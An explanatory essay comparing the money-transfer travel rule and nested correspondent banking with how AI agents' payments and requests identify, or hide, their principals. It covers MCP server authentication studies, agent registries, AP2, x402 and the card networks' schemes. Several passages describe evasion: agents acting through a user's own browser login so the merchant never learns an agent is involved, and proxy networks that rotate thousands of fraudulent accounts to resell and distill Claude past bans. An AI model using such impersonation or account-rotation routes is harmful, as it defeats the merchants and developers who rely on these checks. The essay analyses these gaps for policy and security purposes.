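
Cover payments let some banks hide a customer without deleting anything. Before November 2009, the message that moved the money through New York was normally an MT 202, which Swift had designed for payments between banks. It left out the customers named in the instruction to the hotel's bank.

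| | Message to the hotel's bank | Message to New York before the change | Message to New York after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is paying** | Maria | Maria's bank | Maria's bank, for Maria |
| **Who is being paid** | The hotel | The hotel's bank | The hotel's bank, for the hotel |

Most cover payments were legitimate. Banks used them because the recipient's bank, here the hotel's, got its instructions directly instead of waiting for each intermediary to pass them on. But a New York bank that handled one had no customer names to check against a sanctions list. If investigators had asked it about Maria, it would have found only a transfer between two banks.

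Large banks called for a new message in 2007, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, published guidance on the problem in May 2009. That November, Swift introduced the MT 202 COV. It has required fields for the originator and beneficiary, and the sending bank copies their details from the first message. Banks kept the old MT 202 for payments on their own behalf.

The reform's obvious weakness is that the sending bank chooses which message to use. If Maria's bank uses a plain MT 202 for her payment, the New York bank still sees one bank paying another. It may become suspicious if it notices an unusual pattern, but a single message doesn't show that the payment is for a customer. Still, a bank can no longer blame the format for a missing name, as it could before 2009. Leaving the name out is now either a mistake or a breach of the rules, and a supervisor can prove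 the omission by comparing the two messages.

### Whether the rule reduces crime

Everything so far has been about compliance, but a country can pass a law, a supervisor can fine a firm, and a message can arrive with every field filled in without preventing a crime. Measures of the rule's effect would include how often the information led police to a suspect, how much stolen money victims got back, or how much more criminals had to pay to launder their profits.

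No study appears to have isolated the travel rule's effect on crime. Countries usually adopt it alongside customer checks and duties to report suspicious transactions, so any change could come from those. Nobody can observe the total amount of money laundered, either. Countries have extended the rule to VASPs at different times since 2019, but comparing early and late adopters could mislead because criminals can switch to an exchange in another country. A rise in laundering there could offset a fall in the country that adopted the rule.

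Critics of anti-money-laundering policy therefore argue from its overall results. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows, probably around 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in a 2020 article that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the sums recovered. The estimates of criminal money are rough, but authorities would still be seizing only a small share of it even if the true total were much lower.

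Defenders of the rule answer that seizures are the wrong measure, because a rule that deters a launderer leaves nothing to seize, and a payment record can help convict someone whose money is long gone. The US bank cases offer some support. Standard Chartered's staff would have had no reason to replace a bank's code with a full stop if the information made no difference in New York, so the filters there evidently used it, at least for sanctions. That is good evidence that originator information can stop a payment, but weaker evidence that the customer didn't find another route.

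A more recent case raises the same difficulty. A Cambodian financial group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FATF. The issuer of a stablecoin (a virtual asset that tracks the value of a currency) froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. The group then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Schwartzman takes this as proof that controls shape what criminals do, but it is also an example of criminals getting around them. The control that worked was the issuer's power to freeze assets, and it is unclear whether travel rule data played any part.

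The costs are easier to see, but estimates of them are no more precise. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated in 2023 that financial institutions spend about $206 billion a year worldwide on fighting financial crime. The figure relies on an industry survey and covers every kind of check, so it is a poor guide to what the travel rule costs. A bank that already verifies its customers pays extra mainly to change systems, store data and chase missing details. A small VASP that subscribes to three messaging tools may pay proportionally more. FATF warns that demanding more than Recommendation 16 requires can raise the price of payments and exclude people without making the rule more effective.

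Ordinary customers may be harmed in ways that compliance budgets don't show. Using Swift data, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found in 2016 that when FATF publicly listed a country for weak controls, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%. That drop could reflect less dirty money or families and businesses losing access to banks, and the payment counts can't distinguish between the two.

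The strongest argument for the travel rule is that it helps with tracing. If police already suspect the hotel's account, a message with Maria's name and address can save them from asking each bank in turn. Governments could measure this benefit without estimating how much money criminals launder. They would have to record how often investigators used originator information, how often it was wrong or missing, and whether they could have found the same person without it.

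## What agents in use today pass on about their principals

No published study appears to have measured how often an agent's request reaches a service with its principal's identity attached. Researchers have measured simpler things, such as whether services request identification from callers and what agents publish about who runs them. The payment schemes that companies are building for agents also suggest what a merchant could learn about the principal if everyone adopted those schemes.

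### Servers that accept anonymous callers

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and manually checked 119 of them. All 119 listed their tools to a caller without credentials. The scan is often said to have found that none of about 2,000 servers had authentication, and *AIP* cites it this way, but that is a broader claim than the original report makes.

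Those 119 servers also came from a biased sample. Knostic looked for servers that answered an opening message from an unknown client, so servers that rejected unknown clients were unlikely to be included. The scan is good evidence that many open servers existed, but it can't show what share of all servers was open.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a newer and better estimate in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

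| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The researchers reviewed 100 of the confirmed servers by hand, and all but one were MCP servers. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names and home addresses. The study covers only servers that the search engines could find, which leaves out those on private company networks.

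Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 380 of 414 servers tested in July 2026 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of them may have required a key instead, so this is not the share without authentication. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, and the difference may come from how the two studies found their servers.

Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on April 28, 2026 and more than 21,000 eight days later, but the company had only started scanning on April 24 and was probably still finding services that already existed. Judging by their tool names, 61 of the services in the April count handled travel and bookings, and nine processed payments.

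Even when a server asks for credentials, they may reveal little about who is calling, especially if several agents share a key. MCP's opening message includes a name and version for the calling software, but the caller chooses them. SANS, a security training organisation, recorded one such message from an automated scanner that gave its name as "client" and its version as "0".

OAuth is more informative because the server learns which account is Maria's when she logs in. It is less reliable about the software she is using. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised a way for programs to register themselves without prior approval. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 of these (coincidentally the same number as in Knostic's check) and found at least one security flaw in every one. One type of flaw let an unregistered program pose as a familiar application on the page where the user gives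 consent. But the 119 are not a random sample. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers that companies had put behind strict access controls, and those may well be safer.

Information is also lost at the next step. In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server obtained access to another company's service on the user's behalf, typically under its own client ID. If Maria's assistant reads her notes this way, the note-taking service can tell whose notes they are and which MCP server is requesting them, but the client ID doesn't show which agent made the request. Some servers pass on even less. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that accept requests from anyone and then connect to a private system with their own stored credentials. That system receives requests from a trusted server, with no sign that they came from a stranger.

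### What a public registry of agents contains

A hotel could also look up an unfamiliar agent in a public register. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and link to a file describing what it does and how to reach it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

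| Blockchain | Registered agents | No link to a file | Valid file and a declared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registrations had both a valid file and a declared service. The number of working agents could be lower, because a file can declare a service that doesn't respond.

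Even a complete registration may not identify the operator, because it leads to a blockchain address and a file that the registrant wrote. Some platforms also register agents in bulk and then transfer them. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to other addresses. The registry also has no information about Maria, because a registration describes an agent in general, while the principal can change with every task.

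ERC-8004 also lets customers rate agents, which might help a hotel decide whether to trust an agent it can't identify. But between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated, mainly because their accounts got their first money from the same source. That test could also flag unrelated reviewers who funded their accounts through the same exchange, so I would treat the percentages as rough. The missing evidence is enough reason for a hotel not to rely on the ratings.

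### Why an agent's payment looks like any other transfer

Xiong and colleagues also tried to match payments to registered agents. They looked at x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for things such as data while requesting them over the web. A payment works as follows:

1. The agent asks a server for something.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms.
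3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to move the money.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain.

The money is usually USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The authorisation contains the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a single-use number. It has no field for the agent, its operator, its principal or the task.

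The request and the reply take place outside the blockchain, which records only an ordinary authorised transfer of USDC. People make such transfers for other reasons too, and an agent's payment looks the same in the record. Xiong and colleagues could therefore count only the transfers that might have been x402 payments, so their total is an upper limit.

The researchers also had trouble working out which agent had received the money, because several agents can share a wallet and some are paid through escrow, where a shared account holds the money until the job is done. Of 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment reference, 668 led to the same escrow address. They could unambiguously match a payment to an agent only when it went directly to a wallet that a single agent had declared.

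The payer is no easier to identify. The address could belong to Maria, to the company that runs her assistant, or to a business that pays for thousands of customers from one wallet. (The web request that accompanies a payment can contain personal data, which is a separate problem.)

*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) shows that adding compliance checks to these payments is technically possible. In its demonstration, software checks each payment against rules on sanctions and the source of funds before the money moves. If a payment is too large to approve without more evidence, the software can release part of it and hold the rest in escrow until the buyer supplies that evidence. See and Tan, who work for two Singapore government agencies, name the travel rule among the duties that still apply to agents' payments, but neither of their two scenarios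 sends the originator's details to the beneficiary.

### What a merchant learns from each payment scheme

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies in the most detail what a merchant should receive. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2 relies on signed permissions called mandates. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides them into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay.

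Suppose Maria's assistant books the hotel itself while she is asleep. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the booking would go like this:

1. The assistant drafts both mandates as "open" ones, meaning that they contain limits instead of a particular room and price.
2. Maria reviews them before going to bed, on a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, and approves them. They include the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
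3. The hotel signs an offer for a particular room. The assistant signs "closed" mandates that refer to that exact offer.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which is the company that supplies Maria's card details, and the checkout mandates to the hotel.
5. The credential provider and the hotel each check the limits they have received.

Maria's budget belongs in the Payment Mandate, which doesn't go to the hotel. If the assistant tried to pay €1,150, the credential provider should refuse to release the card details, and the hotel might never learn that her limit was €900. I think this is better than sending the limit to the hotel, which needs to know that the payment is within her budget but could raise its price to match if it knew the limit.

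The hotel doesn't necessarily learn Maria's name from the mandate either. AP2 lets the approval come from her own credential or from a company on "a trust list of Agent Providers". In the second case, the hotel learns only that a known company vouches for her consent. That company may also run the approval screen and supply the card details, because AP2 allows one organisation to play several or all of the roles. The company resembles the ordering bank in a payment chain, but AP2 is a technical specification and can't impose a bank's legal duty to verify its customers.

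AP2 also prohibits the assistant from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Without this rule, the assistant could use the same €900 at two hotels. Neither hotel can check whether the assistant has followed the rule, although the credential provider might notice a second request.

If Maria later disputes the booking, the mandates and the signed receipts show what she approved and what each company saw. The specification does not define how long the companies have to keep these records or how anyone would obtain them.

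The card networks instead start by establishing whether the merchant is dealing with a recognised agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs the web requests it sends to a merchant, which lets the merchant tell it apart from an unknown bot. The agent can also include data that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer, but the signature alone doesn't prove what that customer asked for.

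Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for a particular agent. This helps Mastercard and the cardholder's bank recognise an agent's purchase, but a valid token doesn't show the merchant that the cardholder wanted the purchase. Mastercard has a separate framework for that, Verifiable Intent. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said in September that merchants and others need a consistent way to "verify that actions reflect the user's intent".

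| Scheme | Does the merchant learn the operator? | The principal? | The authority granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | If the operator vouches for the mandate | Possibly only that a known company vouches for her | The limits on the purchase, but not the budget |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa recognises the agent | Sometimes, if she is a returning customer | Not from the signature alone |
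| Mastercard Agent Pay | That Mastercard has accepted the agent | Not from the token alone | Only with additional proof, such as Verifiable Intent |
| x402 | No | A wallet address, which may not be hers | That the wallet's key approved this amount |

The reservation will still have a guest's name on it, but the payment scheme doesn't confirm that name.

### When a second agent joins the chain

This becomes harder when Maria's assistant passes the booking to a travel agent. AP2 says one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another but puts this "outside the scope of the current specification". The open mandates contain the assistant's key, so the travel agent can't sign the closed ones. Either the assistant has to complete the purchase itself, or Maria has to approve new mandates for an agent she may never have heard of.

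In Visa's scheme, the signature belongs to the agent that contacts the merchant. If that is the booking agent, the hotel can confirm that Visa recognises it, but the signature doesn't reveal the two agents that acted before the booking agent. A Mastercard token likewise identifies the agent it was issued for. Either network could keep a record of earlier agents, but the merchant can't infer from a valid signature or token that such a record exists.

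With x402, the booking agent would probably pay the hotel from its own operator's wallet and collect the money from the travel agent separately. The blockchain would then show two transfers with nothing linking them. The revised travel rule addresses a similar gap in ordinary payments by requiring a money transfer company to name the bank the funds came from. x402's payment authorisation has no equivalent field.

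The industry accepts that the problem is unsolved. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it. Shikiar has an interest in saying so, since FIDO is developing standards for this, but the gaps in existing schemes support the point.

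### "Know your agent" in tests and in service

Between September and November 2026, several companies announced "know your agent" projects to check who operates an agent and what its principal allowed it to do. These projects are at very different stages, though news coverage tends to group them together. For comparison, the table also includes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which predates these projects.

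| Project | Status | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | In service, according to Shikiar | Make purchases in travel, retail and financial planning |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust | Live pilot | Pay invoices that the buyer has approved |
| Hyundai Card and Kinexys | Completed first phase of a test | Request currency exchanges within a signed mandate |
| Ant International, Mastercard and Visa | Announced collaboration | Nothing yet under the shared framework |

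Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies' own statement from September 10, lists three areas of work: tracing each agent to a validated party, agreeing on shared requirements for certifying agents, and continuously monitoring agents' transactions. Each network would keep its own checks and make its own decisions. In The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, an Ant executive gives the example of an agent that registers with Ant and wouldn't have to register again with Visa or Mastercard.

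That would save operators work and make agents easier to recognise, but it may not help a merchant identify the principal. The validated party can be an "operator, cardholder, or business", so tracing an agent might lead to Maria or only to the company that runs her assistant. The announcement also doesn't commit the networks to passing this information to merchants.

Daly (2026) reports in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* that Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate an agent before BILL completes the payment. The system is live, but Daly doesn't say how many payments have gone through it. The buyer has already approved the invoice, so the agent has little room to misunderstand what its principal wants.

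In the other pilot, an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, managed the euros in its account at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit. When the agent asked to exchange currency, Kinexys checked its identity and compared the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then make the trade, refer it to a human or refuse it.

Kinexys received all the information that Maria's hotel lacks. But this was close to the easiest case possible, because Hyundai Card was the principal, ran the agent and already had an account with Kinexys. The test also involved only two agents. Later phases will explore one agent dealing with several, which still isn't the same as a task passing through a chain.

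### Agents that declare nothing

Maria's assistant might avoid all of these schemes by opening her browser, where she is already logged in to the hotel's website, and clicking "Book". In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore points out that the website may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would if Maria had clicked the button herself. Software that looks for unusual clicking or typing may sometimes detect the agent, but can't reliably establish whether Maria gave the agent permission.

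This is impersonation. The hotel has better evidence of Maria's identity than it would under most of the payment schemes, because the request comes from her own account. But it doesn't know that an agent is involved, who made the agent or what limit Maria set. Loosemore recommends treating a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

Nobody knows how common such agents are, and the studies of servers and registries can't detect them. Figures about AI shopping can also mislead. Loosemore cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops from generative AI services in the year to July 2025, but the rise was from a tiny base, and most of the visits were by people who had used AI for research and then followed a link.

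Even an honest operator may have a reason to hide its agent. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server can look like fraud even when an agent is doing exactly what its owner asked. The same purchase from Maria's laptop would raise less suspicion. If an agent is more likely to be blocked when it identifies itself, its operator will be tempted to use the customer's browser instead.

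Loosemore proposes limiting the action as well as checking the agent. The hotel could ask for a fresh confirmation before an expensive booking, send a receipt and allow time to cancel. These measures work whether or not the hotel knows that an agent is involved. Maria would probably have caught the mistake if she had received a message on her phone asking her to approve €1,150, unless she had also given her assistant access to her messages.

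## Nested relationships that hide the real customer

When an agent uses Maria's own login, the hotel sees Maria and not the agent. The hotel can also have the opposite problem, seeing an intermediary but not the person behind it. Banks call one version of this "nesting". It is hard to detect because the intermediary is a real customer using its own account, so it passes every check.

### Accounts that banks hold for other banks

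Maria's bank in Ireland needs a bank in New York to make dollar payments for it. The New York bank opens an account for the Irish one, an arrangement called correspondent banking. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, defines a correspondent account as one a bank sets up to receive deposits, make payments or handle other transactions for a foreign financial institution. The definition covers only regular services, so a single trade between two banks doesn't count.

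Now suppose Maria belongs to a small credit union that has no account in New York and sends its members' dollar payments through its account with the Irish bank. This is nested correspondent banking, in which, as FDIC (2024) describes it, financial institutions use a correspondent account through the bank that holds it, without being customers of the correspondent.

Two other arrangements look similar:

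| Arrangement | Who uses the New York account | Whom the New York bank deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correspondent account | The Irish bank, for its own customers | The Irish bank |
| Nested account | The credit union, through the Irish bank | The Irish bank; it may not know about the credit union |
| Payable-through account | The Irish bank's customers, who can operate the account themselves | The Irish bank and, in effect, its customers |
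| Agency | Someone the account holder has authorised, such as an employee | The account holder and the person acting for it |

In a payable-through account, the Irish bank's customers can give the New York bank instructions directly or through a subaccount. According to CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13 Correspondent Banking*, international standards therefore also require the New York bank to be satisfied that the Irish bank has checked those customers and can provide their details on request. Ordinary agency is simpler, because the bank has identified the account holder and knows who may act for that holder.

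Bankers use "nested" only for financial institutions. But the same structure arises whenever a customer lets others use its access, so the word is also useful for software.

### Why banks allow nesting

Nesting is legal, and small institutions often depend on it. Before opening an account for a foreign bank, the New York bank has to look into that bank's business, markets, supervision at home and record on money laundering. This work costs roughly as much for a credit union with 2,000 members as for a national bank, and the credit union would bring in far less revenue. The Irish bank is closer, already knows the credit union and can combine the credit union's payments with many others. Without this arrangement, Maria's credit union might not be able to offer dollar payments.

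Nesting becomes abuse when someone uses it to get around checks. The Irish bank might conceal the credit union from the New York bank, or a company that every large bank has turned away might find a small one willing to let it use an account. Nesting can also go wrong without dishonesty. The New York bank may assume the Irish bank checks everyone who sends money through it, while the Irish bank assumes the credit union does. If the credit union's checks are poor, nobody has properly identified the sender.

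### A complete message that misleads

Suppose Maria gives a small money transfer company $1,500 in cash to pay the hotel. The company is the ordering institution under the travel rule and should send Maria's details. Instead, it instructs its bank as any business paying a bill would, and the message looks like this:

```
Originator:   the transfer company
Account:      the company's own account
Address:      the company's registered office
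Identifier:   the company's tax number
Beneficiary:  the hotel, with its account, town and country
```

Every required field is filled, and the bank has verified everything about the originator. There is no date of birth because companies don't have one. The message would be the same if one of the company's employees had stayed at the hotel, so checks for missing or badly formatted data can't distinguish the two payments.

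In a nested relationship, the bank receives accurate information about the wrong party. Nobody has to alter or omit anything in a message, as foreign banks did when they removed Iranian names from dollar payments. The account's overall activity may reveal the problem, for example if a company with six employees pays for 400 hotel rooms in a week. The US rules therefore require banks to review each correspondent account periodically and compare its activity with what they expected when they opened it.

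A nested payment can mislead even when it carries Maria's name. If the credit union collected her details but the message names the Irish bank as the ordering institution, the New York bank will believe that the Irish bank verified them. Later institutions in a payment chain rely on the first one's checks, and they can't judge the quality of those checks if they are wrong about who did them.

### The branches behind Habib Bank's customer

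Habib Bank, the largest bank in Pakistan, opened a New York branch in 1978, mainly to process dollar payments. Al Rajhi Bank, the largest private bank in Saudi Arabia, held an account at Habib's head office. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017), a law firm's summary of charges by New York's Department of Financial Services, almost a quarter of the New York branch's transactions were with Al Rajhi.

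During a 2016 examination and a related investigation, the regulator found that the same account also processed payments for several of Al Rajhi's affiliates, including branches in Malaysia and Jordan. The New York branch's managers did not know about this arrangement. The affiliates did not appear in the customer file or the correspondence, and the branch's monitoring system did not detect them.

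In August 2017, the department sought a penalty of almost $630 million. Habib called this disproportionate, but settled on September 7 for $225 million and agreed to give up its New York licence. An independent consultant also had to review more of its past transactions.

The penalty covered much more than nesting. Staff had cleared 855 alerts without proper review, and more than 13,000 payment messages lacked essential information, such as the identities of the ultimate originator and beneficiary. Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017) adds that, according to the order, unsafe "nested activity" let sanctioned entities send money through the branch anonymously. The accounts of the case show that a bank can process billions of dollars for a customer without knowing which institutions use that customer's account, although they don't link the branches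 in Malaysia and Jordan to any particular crime.

### An exchange inside an exchange

Crypto exchanges can be nested too. A nested exchange holds accounts at larger exchanges and trades through them for its own customers. The larger exchange sees one customer placing many orders, and the people behind those orders deal only with the nested exchange.

On September 21, 2021, the US sanctioned a crypto exchange, Suex, for the first time. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Robust Actions to Counter Ransomware* (2021), Suex had handled the proceeds of at least eight kinds of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. More than 40% of Suex's known transactions involved illicit actors. The Record's *US Treasury sanctions cryptocurrency exchange linked to ransomware operations* put the amount Suex had helped launder since 2018 at over $160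 million. Suex was registered in the Czech Republic but operated from Moscow and St Petersburg.

The announcement didn't describe Suex as nested, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury did that November, when it sanctioned a second exchange, Chatex, for materially supporting Suex and the threat from ransomware criminals. It said Chatex had direct ties with Suex and had used it as a nested exchange to conduct transactions. A Chatex customer could therefore be two steps away from the larger exchange that carried out a trade. The Treasury traced over half of Chatex's known transactions directly to illicit or high-risk activities, such as darknet markets and ransomware.

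Investigators found these links by analysing transactions, with help from the FBI in the Suex case. Transfers on a blockchain are public, so analysts can follow them without seeing an exchange's files, whereas the examiners at Habib needed access to the bank. But analysts have to work out who controls each address, and trades between customers of the same exchange usually don't appear on the blockchain. The Treasury's percentages therefore cover only the transactions it knew about.

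The sanctions froze any property the two exchanges had under US jurisdiction and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with them. Neither exchange received a fine, but sanctions are a severe penalty for a nested exchange because it can't operate if larger exchanges close its accounts. The Treasury also sanctioned three companies that had supported Chatex.

US authorities still pursue intermediaries in this way. PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) reported in November that the Treasury had sanctioned eight Canadian currency dealers, many of which had dealt with sanctioned Iranian exchanges.

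### Account numbers that point to other accounts

A virtual account number looks like an ordinary one but redirects payments to a "master" account. A booking site might give each guest a different number, so that when Maria's $1,500 arrives in the master account, the site knows which reservation it is for. According to FATF's draft guidance on the travel rule, most uses are legitimate, but other institutions usually can't tell that a number is virtual.

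An account number can conceal the country where the account is held. The international account numbers used in Europe begin with a country code. If the number on Maria's invoice begins with "IE", her bank may treat the payment as domestic and send only her account number, even if the master account is in Turkey. The revised Recommendation 16 therefore requires that it be possible to identify from the message which institution holds each party's account and in which country, but it doesn't specify how institutions should achieve this.

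The number can also hide who is being paid. If the booking site collects money for 3,000 hotels, a message that names only the site doesn't identify Maria's hotel. The ISO 20022 message format has two extra fields that can help. The "ultimate debtor" is the party for whom the originator is paying, and the "ultimate creditor" is the party for whom the beneficiary is collecting.

| Field | Maria pays a hotel through a booking site | A corporate group's treasury company pays a subsidiary's hotel bill |
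|---|---|---|
| Debtor (originator) | Maria | The treasury company |
| Ultimate debtor | Empty | The subsidiary |
| Creditor (beneficiary) | The booking site | The hotel |
| Ultimate creditor | The hotel | Empty |

Maria's bank can fill in the ultimate creditor only if she knows who it is, and she will probably copy whatever is on the invoice. FATF therefore puts much of the burden on the institution that issues the virtual number. That institution should require its customers to show on their invoices who really owns the account and where it is. The draft also asks issuers to consider four precautions:

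- issuing a number only for a legitimate, documented purpose
- identifying whoever uses each number, as well as the master account's holder
- monitoring each number separately
- requiring customers who pass numbers on to their own customers to collect information about those users and provide it on request.

According to the draft, Germany has required banks to record in a database each virtual number they issue to a non-bank financial institution, along with the end customer. FATF also mentions adding a prefix to show that a number is virtual. That would be the simplest solution for Maria's bank, but it would require a change to the standards for account numbers.

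The extra fields name only one more party at each end. If the ultimate creditor is collecting money for someone else, that person still doesn't appear. The fields also depend on the intermediary to fill them in honestly. In the earlier example, the transfer company could have named Maria in the message but left her out.

### What a bank must know about its customer's customers

A New York bank might serve hundreds of foreign banks with millions of customers each, too many for it to check. FATF (2016) clarified that it doesn't have to. Instead, it judges how well each foreign bank does its own checks. Recommendation 13 requires it to assess the foreign bank's controls against money laundering, consider how well that bank is supervised, get approval from senior managers and clearly understand which bank is responsible for what.

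US regulations take the same approach. The examiners' manual says there is no general requirement for a bank to investigate a foreign institution's customers. The rules are stricter for foreign banks that:

- have an offshore licence, which bars them from serving the country that issued it
- have a licence from a country that international bodies, with US agreement, have found uncooperative on money laundering
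- have a licence from a country that the US Treasury has singled out for special measures.

The US bank must then find out whether the foreign bank lets other foreign banks use its account. If so, the US bank must take reasonable steps to learn enough to assess and reduce the risk, which can include identifying those banks. It also needs a procedure for cases where it can't complete these checks, covering when to refuse or close an account, suspend transactions or report suspicious activity.

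For other foreign banks, asking about nesting is a matter of judgement. The manual's examples of suitable policies are not legal requirements, but the law firm Perkins Coie read their inclusion as a sign that a bank's procedures should address each one.

The Habib order faulted the bank for processing billions of dollars with Al Rajhi without information about Al Rajhi's customers. Clifford Chance argued that this made it less clear whether banks need to know their customers' customers, just as FATF was trying to resolve the confusion. The order and FATF's position aren't strictly contradictory, because a bank may need to ask about underlying customers when it sees suspicious activity or a possible sanctions problem. But a bank that misjudges when to ask finds out only when an examiner arrives, so closing the account may seem safer than asking questions.

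Most changes in 2026 have added flexibility. In February, FFIEC (2026) removed references to "reputation risk" from several sections of the manual, including the one on payable-through accounts. Reputation risk is the risk that a customer will damage a bank's public standing even if the bank has broken no rule. The section on correspondent accounts has not changed since August 2023, when the agencies reorganised it without changing the requirements.

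Broader reforms are still proposals. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a July plan by the Federal Reserve, similar to one other agencies proposed in April, to focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. Under such a policy, missing one small nested bank might matter less, while decade-long failures like Habib's would presumably still count. On November 17, FinCEN also proposed new rules on checking customers. FDIC (2026) welcomed the added flexibility and said the public would have 60 days to comment after publication in the Federal Register.

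### When the customer is a piece of software

Most companies that offer an AI assistant don't train the model themselves. A travel company might pay a model developer for access and send all its customers' requests with one API key. The developer can identify the travel company but not Maria, one of thousands of people behind that key. The hotel is in the same position if the booking agent's operator also takes bookings from a dozen smaller assistants. Both arrangements are nested relationships in the broader sense, and neither is suspicious in itself. They let small companies offer services they couldn't build alone.

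Agents can also start subagents to handle part of a task. Suppose Maria's assistant starts one to compare prices, and the subagent contacts the hotel under the assistant's identity. If the same company runs both for Maria, the hotel knows less about which process made the request, but no customer is hidden. The relationship becomes nested when the subagent belongs to another company or is working for somebody else. No published case of abuse appears to depend on a subagent.

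The signed delegation records described earlier reveal a nested party only if the intermediary mentions it. Suppose a stranger pays the travel company to place a booking, and the company starts a new record with itself as the principal:

```
Principal:  Travel company                      [signature]
1           Travel company to booking agent     [signature]
2           Booking agent to hotel              [signature]
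```

All the signatures are valid, and no agent has exceeded the authority it received. Like the transfer company's payment message, the record is misleading because it begins one step too late. The hotel can't detect this from the signatures, since a travel company could also be booking a room for its own employee.

### Resold access to Claude

The best-documented case so far involves access to models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibited these companies from distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

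Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through proxy services that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

The Saudi bank's affiliates all shared one account, so a thorough review of that account could have exposed them. The proxy network instead spread its customers over thousands of accounts, each of which might have looked unremarkable, so Anthropic had to find connections between them. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic also used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

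Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, but it competes with all three and hasn't published the underlying data. There is independent evidence of the resale market. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. They kept prices low partly by using stolen credentials and by selling customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

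Some sellers also deceive their buyers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* explains that a customer who chooses an expensive model may be routed to a cheaper, weaker one without knowing it. The developer, meanwhile, doesn't know who is using its model. Some cheap access comes from less clearly illegal sources, such as pooled free credits, unused quotas and subscriptions split among several people.

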